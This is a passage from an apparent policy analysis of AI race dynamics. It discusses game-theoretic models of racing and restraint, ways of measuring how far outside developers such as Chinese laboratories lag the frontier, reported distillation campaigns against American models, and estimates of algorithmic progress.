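Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, treat followers as harmless. In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Only the more advanced firm creates a risk of disaster, which would end both firms' profits forever. It is as if disaster would strike at some unknown level of technology, so a follower is safe at any level the leader has already passed.

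A leader keeps advancing as long as the proportional gain in profit is greater than the risk of disaster. If one more month of advancing would permanently raise profits by 1 percent but carried a 2 percent risk of losing them all, the leader would do better to stop.

When each firm immediately sees whether the other has stopped, the frontier always ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop too. Neither firm goes beyond the upper limit, because each knows the other will see it stop there and stop too.

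A leader's incentive to continue depends on how far behind its rival is. In one of the paper's examples, two firms share a market, and the firm with better technology has the larger share. With one set of the paper's illustrative values, the proportional gain from advancing is 0.3 plus the rival's market share. The risk starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows as the technology advances. The table shows where the leader would stop, calculated from the paper's formulas.

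| Technology level at which the rival stops | Level at which the leader stops | Risk of disaster per unit of time at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.74 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.80 |

The leader stops sooner when its rival stops further back, because a leader with most of the market gains little by taking the rest, while a firm level with its rival still has half the market to win. In this model, a wider gap never makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find the opposite for capable and hostile followers.

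The disagreement is largely about where the danger comes from. If a certain level of AI is dangerous no matter who builds it, the leader will run into the danger first, and followers that repeat its steps add little risk. If the danger comes from carelessness, a follower could cause a disaster with technology the leader had already handled safely. Both are possible with AI, but carelessness better describes the danger from a follower that has obtained the leader's capabilities without learning its precautions.

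Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which a second firm close to the frontier matters almost as much as the leader. They conjecture, but have not proved, that in that version, when one firm stops, the race becomes safer for those still in it, which could encourage them to continue for longer. This suggests that a program's pause might prolong the race among outsiders.

Their main result also depends on each firm knowing what the other is doing. If news that a rival has stopped takes long enough to arrive, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would fall behind while its rival carried on unaware. Doubts about the rival's intentions are even more damaging. Suppose that each firm thinks the other might be a type that never stops under any circumstances. With one set of the paper's illustrative values, and an average delay of two units of time before the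 news arrives, the formulas give three outcomes:

- If each firm believes there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational, neither ever stops.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, they might both stop immediately or both race forever.
- Above about 17 percent, it pays to stop first if the rival seems likely to hold out, and the probability that two rational firms race forever shrinks as trust grows.

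These thresholds are low because the example assumes an extremely dangerous technology, which would cause a disaster after one unit of time on average. With a less dangerous technology, firms would need more trust before they were willing to stop.

The model doesn't include a developer that starts behind, because the firms move at the same speed and a gap appears only when one stops. It also assumes that stopping is permanent, but a government program could resume work at any time. Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit no longer holds if firms can restart, although the threat of restarting might persuade a rival to stop early.

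### Which outsiders would gamble?

Whether an outside developer would take more risks depends mainly on how bad it thinks the program's success would be and whether cutting corners would give it a real chance of winning. No one has measured either for actual developers, so the following are judgments based on the models.

Most American startups would probably give up trying to lead. They could expect to benefit from the program's success, so their enmity should be low. With an enmity of 0.2 and a 10 percent risk of disaster, a startup would need a 40 percent chance of winning to justify rushing, and few would have that against a program that had absorbed the leading laboratories. A startup running out of money might be an exception. If losing the race would end the company, its founders might take risks that a healthy company would not.

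The Chinese government has the strongest reason to gamble because the outcome affects its security, and China's laboratories are capable enough that rushing could plausibly work. At an enmity of 0.9, even a 2 percent chance of winning would justify a 10 percent risk of disaster. The laboratories might be more cautious, since they need to keep their customers and may care less than their government about which country leads. The danger would therefore grow if the government took control of their decisions, and an American merger might give it a reason to do so.

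Publicly funded efforts in India, Europe and the Gulf are less likely to gamble. Their governments are on better terms with the United States, and a domestic AI industry can be valuable to them without being the best in the world.

Developers that mainly copy the leader have little reason to gamble. A copier learns while it waits, because the leader does the expensive and dangerous work of finding out what is possible. If it rushed ahead, it would have to do that work itself. Many open-weight developers are at least partly in this position. However, their restraint lasts only while there is something to copy. If the program stopped work or kept its discoveries secret, copiers would have to do more of their own research or stop advancing. An open-weight developer can also increase the risk without gambling, since a more hostile group could use the model it publishes.

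### Followers that are not racing

Many followers may have no interest in catching up. A company can profit from AI that is cheap, works well in a particular language, or suits a particular industry, without having the world's most capable system. Forethought's observation that two AGI projects could split the market and still cover their costs also implies that second place can be worth having. A developer with a profitable business would put it at risk by cutting corners.

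In Fudenberg and Koh's market example, the frontier would stop at a level of 1.0, with or without a rival, if market shares did not depend on whose technology was better. When better technology wins a larger share and two firms stay tied, the frontier stops at 3.5. UChicago Harris (2026), describing the working paper on the AGI race by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, similarly reports that managing the risks may depend as much on economics as on technology.

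This is a good argument against treating every outsider as a desperate rival, and it probably applies to most of them. It is a weaker argument that outsiders are safe. A company serving a niche still improves its products, and even if it never tried to lead, its systems could eventually become dangerous enough for ordinary carelessness to cause an accident. The argument is also weak for foreign laboratories, because their government might pay them to race even if they would rather serve their customers. One determined follower would be enough to recreate the danger.

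### Can a wider lead make matters worse?

In theory, a wider lead can make a follower take more risks, but only if the follower is hostile and has a realistic chance of winning. As the gap grows, such a follower loses hope of winning safely and begins to gamble. The risk falls again only when the gap is so wide that gambling is pointless, so below that point a somewhat larger lead may be worse than a smaller one.

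Theory supports such a threshold, but the experiment provides little support for it. No one has estimated how many months of lead would be needed to reach the threshold, and it can't be calculated from Stafford and colleagues' model, because the model's levels of knowledge do not correspond to any amount of time. The threshold would also differ between outsiders. A lead large enough to make every startup give up might leave a Chinese state project in the range where taking risks is most attractive.

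A program could make followers less likely to gamble without widening its lead. In Stafford and colleagues' model, lowering enmity never increases the risk of disaster. *The IAEA Solution*, a related paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but the size of the lead still matters when the rewards for being ahead are high.

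The threshold also limits how much of its lead a program could use. Suppose a hostile outsider gambles only when it is less than 15 months behind, and the program is 24 months ahead. If the program pauses and the outsider gains a month for every month of the pause, the outsider will be close enough to gamble after nine months. The program would still be about 15 months ahead, but continuing the pause could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

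## How is a lead measured, and how far behind are outside developers now?

In spring 2026, two sets of tests produced very different estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was behind the American frontier. According to DeepSeek's own results, it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found in its own tests that the model performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

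Both figures are calendar leads, and they differ because they come from different tests. A consolidated program that planned a pause around the wrong figure could lose its lead before the pause ended.

### Matching dates on a test

The simplest way to measure a calendar lead is to take the follower's newest model, find the leader's earliest model that did equally well on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks), and count the months between their release dates. The result is easy to understand but depends heavily on the benchmark.

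Many benchmarks are now too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. The table shows some scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91% | 91% | 96% |
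| Fixing software, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| Rewriting software, non-public test (PortBench) | 42% | 61% | 78% |
| Computer security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39% | 48% | 71% |

The Chinese model looks level with the best American ones on the mathematics test because all three score too close to full marks for the test to separate them. The gap is wide on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. CAISI does not publish that test, so developers can't have tuned their models to it. Z.ai, using its own reported results, had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding.

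DeepSeek's two-month figure has the same weakness, because DeepSeek chose the tests. CAISI committed to its own list of tests before it saw the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the American models on many of the tests DeepSeek had reported and did worse on several DeepSeek had not reported.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is even harder to interpret. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that in October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model only 3 percent behind the best American one, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark, LiveBench. Less than two months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores of 47 for the best Chinese model and 65 for the best American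 one on another index, a gap of 28 percent. The second gap is larger because the two scales have different tests and different ceilings, not because China fell that far behind in eight weeks. Neither percentage can be converted into months without knowing how fast scores on that scale usually rise.

Matching dates also doesn't measure how long a follower will need to reach the current frontier. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Both scored about 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was at 60. The 3.4 months measure how long ago the frontier was at 51, and GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, might need much longer than that to reach 60. This method can therefore make a follower look close just after the leader has made its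 largest advance.

### Combining many tests

Composite indices reduce the dependence on any single test. CAISI treats AI models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model answers correctly is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model has an even chance of answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of success, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time.

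Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes a similar scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 scores 150 on it, and GPT-5.5 scores 158. Epoch has found that the frontier now rises by 14 to 15 points a year, which gives a rough conversion from points to time:

gap in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

A 5-point gap therefore equals about four months. If progress doubled in speed, the same gap would equal only two months, even though the follower would be no closer in ability. This matters because AI may soon do much of the work of AI research, which could speed up progress. As of August 2026, Epoch's data showed no recent acceleration, according to a report on automated AI research from the think tank IFP, but Anthropic's own measurements suggested that its latest models were on a faster trend.

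Epoch AI's best-known estimate is that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones and 8 points lower on the index. These figures seem inconsistent, because at 14.5 points a year, an 8-point gain should take more than six months.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that a model has caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates every score. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of these trials, even if its actual score is lower. When Epoch requires the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the average lag rises from four months to six, so the four-month figure is closer to a lower estimate.

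Small changes in score can also produce large changes in the lag, because frontier models arrive at intervals. At the end of March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, just below GPT-5, which had been released almost eight months earlier. Three weeks later Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.6 Max, which scored 150.2, just above GPT-5. The next clearly stronger model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before Qwen 3.6 Max. An improvement of about one point, well within the margin of error, had cut the apparent lag by almost three months.

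Indices change over time as well. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average open-weight gap at about 7 points and described it as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In its May 2026 table, those two models are less than 3 points apart. The Artificial Analysis index has also changed its tests. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on it in June, but by late November the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored only 47. Tracking a lead over several years therefore requires recalculating old scores on the new scale.

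### Task length and computing power

A lead can also be measured by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. If the leader's horizon is eight hours and the follower's is two, the follower needs two doublings to reach the leader's current level. IFP gives a doubling time of roughly seven months, which makes the lag 14 months. But METR, the organization that publishes these measurements, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which makes the lag about six months.

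Horizons are attractive because they describe work that people recognize, but METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It estimated that one of Anthropic's models had already reached at least that length. METR can therefore show that a follower is behind that model, but not how far behind.

The computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its ability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used about 1/86 as many to train Kimi K2.5, released six months later, yet Kimi scored slightly higher on Epoch's index (148.2 against 147.4). Epoch labels the Grok 4 estimate speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Moonshot would have achieved a similar score with far less compute. Compute is a better guide to how fast a developer could advance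 next, and a huge data center is harder to hide than a model.

### How far behind are outside developers?

The most thorough tests of outside developers' models concern cyberattacks, because governments worry about them most. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like one released five months before it.

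The gap was wider on long tasks. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than one that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even then. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months, so the lag seemed to be shrinking.

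AISI warned against projecting that trend forward, because two American models had just made unusually large advances in cyber capability. A test published later that month supports the warning. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. On a test of 41 real software flaws, the leading models gained full control of the target about 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. Yet in the same month Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's general index. By September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

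Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind in interpreting photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a test of spatial reasoning. In October, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber capability. The October result covers only cyber skills, though Tom's Hardware presents it as a gap in general intelligence.

The table lists the main estimates, with measurement dates in the first column. The three lags marked "calculated" come from matching dates using the scores in Epoch's May 2026 table. Epoch does not report these lags.

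| Date | Outside developer | Measure | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan. 2023 – Oct. 2025 | Best open-weight models | ECI | 3 on average | Epoch AI |
| Jan. – May 2026 | Best open-weight models | ECI | 4 on average, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks in four fields | About 6 overall, 4 in cyber | CAISI |
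| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks | 4–7 | AISI |
| Sept. 2026 | Open-weight models | Spatial reasoning | About 7 | Epoch AI |
| Oct. 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus (closed Chinese model) | ECI | About 8 (calculated) | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark (closed American model) | ECI | About 2 (calculated) | Epoch AI |
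| April 2024 | Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x22B (French open-weight model) | ECI | About 13 (calculated) | Epoch AI |

The most reasonable estimate from these figures is that the leading Chinese developers are six to eight months behind. The shorter estimates rely on lenient matching or cover only short cyber tasks, and Epoch acknowledges that its average probably understates the gap because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. Closed Chinese models don't appear to be ahead of the open-weight ones, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, outscored both Alibaba models.

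The gap may have widened since the summer. Tom's Hardware says that tighter American rules have made it harder for Chinese laboratories to rent advanced chips abroad, and that Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases. It suggests the lag could reach nine months if American companies also succeed in blocking distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. The nine-month figure is a trade-press forecast rather than a measurement.

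There is less evidence on other outside developers. The figure for Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, is more than two years old and a poor guide to its position today. Meta is a large company, but it is the best-documented American developer outside the three that have recently led Epoch's index or come close. Most American startups release too little to compare, and a general index may understate the capabilities of those that build specialized products.

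### What a merger would change

Among the leading American laboratories, the gaps are much shorter. By Epoch AI's count, the lead among frontier models changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. On Epoch's scores, Google DeepMind took the lead in November 2025, OpenAI regained it 23 days later, Google retook it in February, and OpenAI was ahead again two weeks after that. Google's February lead over OpenAI's best model was less than a point, far too small to be statistically meaningful.

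After a merger, the program's lead would be measured against the strongest developer left out. The next table uses Epoch's scores to estimate this lead for a hypothetical program that includes OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score in late April 2026. It converts points to months at 14.5 points a year.

| Strongest developer left out | Its best model in Epoch's table | Points behind | Months behind |
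|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 7.8 | 6.4 |

Merging all the American developers in the table would raise the program's lead from weeks to about six months. Leaving out Meta alone would cut that by almost half, and leaving out Anthropic or Google DeepMind would cut it by more than half. A merger of only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would still face an American rival about three and a half months behind.

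The Anthropic row probably understates how strong the company was, because it leaves out Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model from the same month. CAISI found that Mythos Preview did about as well as GPT-5.5 on PortBench, and it did better on SWE-Bench Verified. A program without Anthropic might have had no lead.

The list also changes quickly. In September, according to The Korea Times, the models ranked above Kimi K3 came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI. A plan made in April to merge four laboratories could have left out a fifth that, by September, had a better model than any Chinese developer.

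### Capabilities that nobody outside can see

All these measurements cover models that outsiders can test. The models a developer keeps to itself may be more capable, and a simple correction shows how much this could matter:

true lead = measured lead + the leader's release delay − the follower's release delay

If the program's best public model is six months ahead of an outsider's, but the program is using internal models that it will not release for another four months, its true lead could be ten months. If the outsider also holds its own models back for two months, the true lead is eight. Epoch says its figures may also understate the gap because leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

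A program could more easily overestimate its lead over a foreign state project than over an open-weight company, because a company that wants people to use its models must eventually publish them, while a military project might publish nothing. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies improve how they collect and analyze information on foreign AI development. It also warns that automating AI research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it offers the public. That would make public benchmarks less informative just as the lead became more important.

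A secret program would create the opposite problem for outsiders. Suppose it stops releasing models while it is six months ahead and continues work at the same speed. Six months later, an outsider matches the program's last public model and appears to have caught up, although the program is still six months ahead. The outsider might race harder, believing it can win. It might instead assume that the program is years ahead and either give up or, if it is hostile, gamble. If the program later paused, outsiders would have no way to tell.

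### Does it help if rivals know the gap?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. In their model, each of two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, whereas their earlier model assumed that a firm that stopped could never start again. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 (no progress) and 1 (as fast as a firm racing at full speed). A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible only when the more capable firm advances beyond what safety knowledge can handle.

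A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's improves, with α larger than β. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at g(α − β), with no risk of disaster. Starting level with each other and with safety, both do better by holding back when:

effective risk of disaster from racing ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

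The effective risk is a constant rate used in place of the changing danger as the firms race further ahead of safety. If α is 60 percent a year, β is 20 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed, racing together would add 20 percentage points a year to each firm's profit growth. Restraint is then better for both firms if the effective risk of disaster from racing is above 20 percent a year.

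Restraint may still fail, because a firm that speeds up alone doesn't lose ground to its rival's progress, and so gains more than it would if both sped up. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study, in which each firm reacts to the current state of the race and not to its history. When the danger is moderate, both racing and restraint can be stable, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects of the other. When the danger is high, only restraint is stable. Restraint here is possible even when one firm is ahead, because the leader can stop at a chosen distance ahead of safety and wait for either safety or its rival to catch up.

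The model represents hidden capabilities as a delay between development and deployment. A firm's new capabilities bring profit and risk, and become visible to its rival, only when the firm deploys them. If the delay is L months, a firm that secretly races while its rival keeps pace with safety gains (1 − g)L months of full-speed progress before the rival can respond. If g is one half, the firm gains one month from a two-month delay and six months from a one-year delay, so a longer delay makes cheating more tempting. This is a theoretical result about two profit-maximizing firms, although Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

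Armstrong and colleagues reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They modeled three levels of information: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. The percentages below are the probabilities of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. As before, µ is how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions.

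| Enmity and importance of skill | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the safest case is the one where teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows nothing gains from skipping precautions only if its rival is close enough for that to change who wins, but it bears the extra risk whenever it wins. Once teams know their own capabilities, weak ones take more risks because they are unlikely to win on skill alone. When teams know everyone's capabilities, a leader takes risks if a rival is close behind.

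A program made up of the world's leading laboratories could hardly be completely ignorant, so the last two columns matter more. Publishing everyone's capabilities raises the probability of disaster from 33 to 42 percent when enmity is high and skill matters a lot, but lowers it from 56 to 42 percent when enmity is lower and skill matters less. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest sharing more when both enmity and the importance of skill are low, and less when either is high. They also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

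The two papers disagree mainly because information plays a different role in each model. In the older model, each team chooses its precautions once and can't respond to what its rivals do, so knowing where they stand only helps it decide how much risk is worth taking to win, which can encourage a close race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm holds back partly because its rival can see and respond to any attempt to speed up, so knowing whether a rival is still advancing can help prevent a close race.

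A program might be able to let inspectors confirm that its data centers are not training a more capable model, without disclosing how capable its existing models are. IFP recommends that the US government work with industry to prototype this kind of verification technology, which is not yet ready for use.

If close rivals cut safety once they know the gap, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find, disclosing the gap improves safety only when it is large. The older model partly supports this, because a leader that doesn't know the size of its gap has to allow for a close rival, even if its lead is wide enough for full safety.

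A program would therefore have a reason to publish evidence of a wide lead and conceal a narrow one. But if it regularly published its test results while it was far ahead and then stopped, outside developers would probably conclude that they were catching up.

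## How do outside developers catch up?

An outside developer can gain on the leader by making its own discoveries or by acquiring the leader's. Gan's model of a follower includes a term for the follower's own research and another for diffusion from the leader. A consolidated program could slow diffusion by keeping its discoveries secret, but it would have much less influence over outsiders' own research. How fast its lead shrank would therefore depend on how much of the outsiders' progress comes from the leader.

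### Published research and departing staff

When a developer publishes a new method, every outsider can use it, from a startup to a foreign state project. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

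Leading developers publish much less than they used to. OpenAI disclosed the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues attribute this reluctance to the commercial value of the methods and the risk of misuse.

A developer that keeps its methods secret still reveals what is possible when it releases a product. OpenAI's o1 was one of the first models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months while using less training compute. Even without OpenAI's methods, DeepSeek knew the approach worked and could invest in it with less risk of failure.

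Pilz and colleagues thought that as publication declined, efficiency improvements came to spread mainly through employees changing companies. A researcher who leaves can spare a new employer many expensive experiments, though nobody has measured how many months such a hire saves. American startups are most likely to benefit, but they need enough compute to use what the new employee knows.

Former employees' knowledge goes out of date as the program advances. If the program paused, their knowledge would stay up to date, and each departure would bring outsiders closer to the program's current methods.

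### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer can also use the stronger model to write practice tasks or grade the weaker model's work. This requires only access to the stronger model and some compute for training, so many kinds of outside developers can do it.

Distillation can save a very large share of training compute. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. But the original was a small model that anyone could download. A rival that sees only a frontier model's answers might save much less.

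In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee, also in February, that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

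Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Copying can therefore begin within a day of a release, though this case doesn't show how long the copier's own model takes to improve.

The US government made broader accusations in September. A joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of words that models read and write) from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's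 knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and claim that it significantly shortens development, but they don't say by how many months.

The agencies say, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, so if the agencies are right, an American model's answers helped improve a Chinese one within weeks. Even so, Kimi K3 did far worse than the leading American models in that month's British and American tests of real software flaws.

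### How much does distillation explain?

Good evidence shows that Chinese developers copied American models on a large scale, but the evidence about how much this helped them catch up is much weaker. The number of exchanges measures only the effort that went into copying. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the copied data, and Anthropic offers no such comparison.

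The quantities are also hard to interpret. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude contained 5,000 tokens, DeepSeek would have collected 750 million tokens, whereas developers train large models on trillions. Copied reasoning may teach a model far more than the same amount of ordinary web text, but its value depends on what it contains.

The agencies list Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, several months before either of those American models came out, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation. If they are right, DeepSeek's own research was less efficient than it appeared, and losing access to American models would slow it down more.

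The American laboratories making these accusations also have an interest in them, because they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic presents distillation as a further reason for chip export controls, which it already supported. Fortune (2026) reported that it is hard to tell where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins.

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called them a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, and a foreign ministry spokesperson credited the country's progress to self-reliance, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The commerce ministry said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*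 (2026) relays a claim that the American startup Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, among others, to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

A developer that sells access to its models can make distillation harder but probably can't prevent it. The agencies recommend watching for accounts that run day and night and altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) explains that providers can also switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them. These measures don't help when a copier never contacts the provider. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought records of conversations other people had through legitimate accounts.

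### Reaching the same capability with less compute

Outsiders would keep advancing even if they could learn nothing more from the leader. Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a follower with a fraction of the leader's hardware can eventually match a model it once had far too little compute to train. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that developers of cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year.

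Estimates of how fast the compute requirement falls vary widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the requirement halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold each year. The true halving time could plausibly be from 5 to 14 months.

A later paper with the same lead author put the figure at about 6 times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability. They first estimated k, the amount by which capability rises with the logarithm of compute when a developer's methods stay the same. They then calculated how much frontier models improved each year beyond what their extra compute could explain, an amount they call Δb. The annual reduction in required compute is:

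e^(Δb/k) = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Small errors in k make a large difference because k is in the exponent. The value of 0.168 is an average from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with only four models in each. The second generation alone gives a reduction by a factor of 4 each year, and the third gives a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues' full range is from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For particular scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the researcher tracked the smallest amount of compute that developers had needed so far to reach each score, and measured how fast that amount fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a 16-fold drop per year, and an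 average that gave more weight to scores with better data was about 60-fold.

The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* checks the result against two of Alibaba's models. The second came out seven and a half months after the first and did better with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year. One critic attributed the high figures to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the researcher removed them, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. The results still range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, depending on the score. The researcher forecast 20 times for the following year, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

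These estimates differ partly because they measure different things:

- The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The MIRI analysis also captures gains from later stages, such as training a model to reason.
- The MIRI analysis includes distilled models, because it asks how quickly followers catch up by any means. The main estimate in the 2025 paper excludes them.
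- Newer models may score higher because their developers tuned them to the tests. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, and the MIRI analysis counts only the compute used in training.

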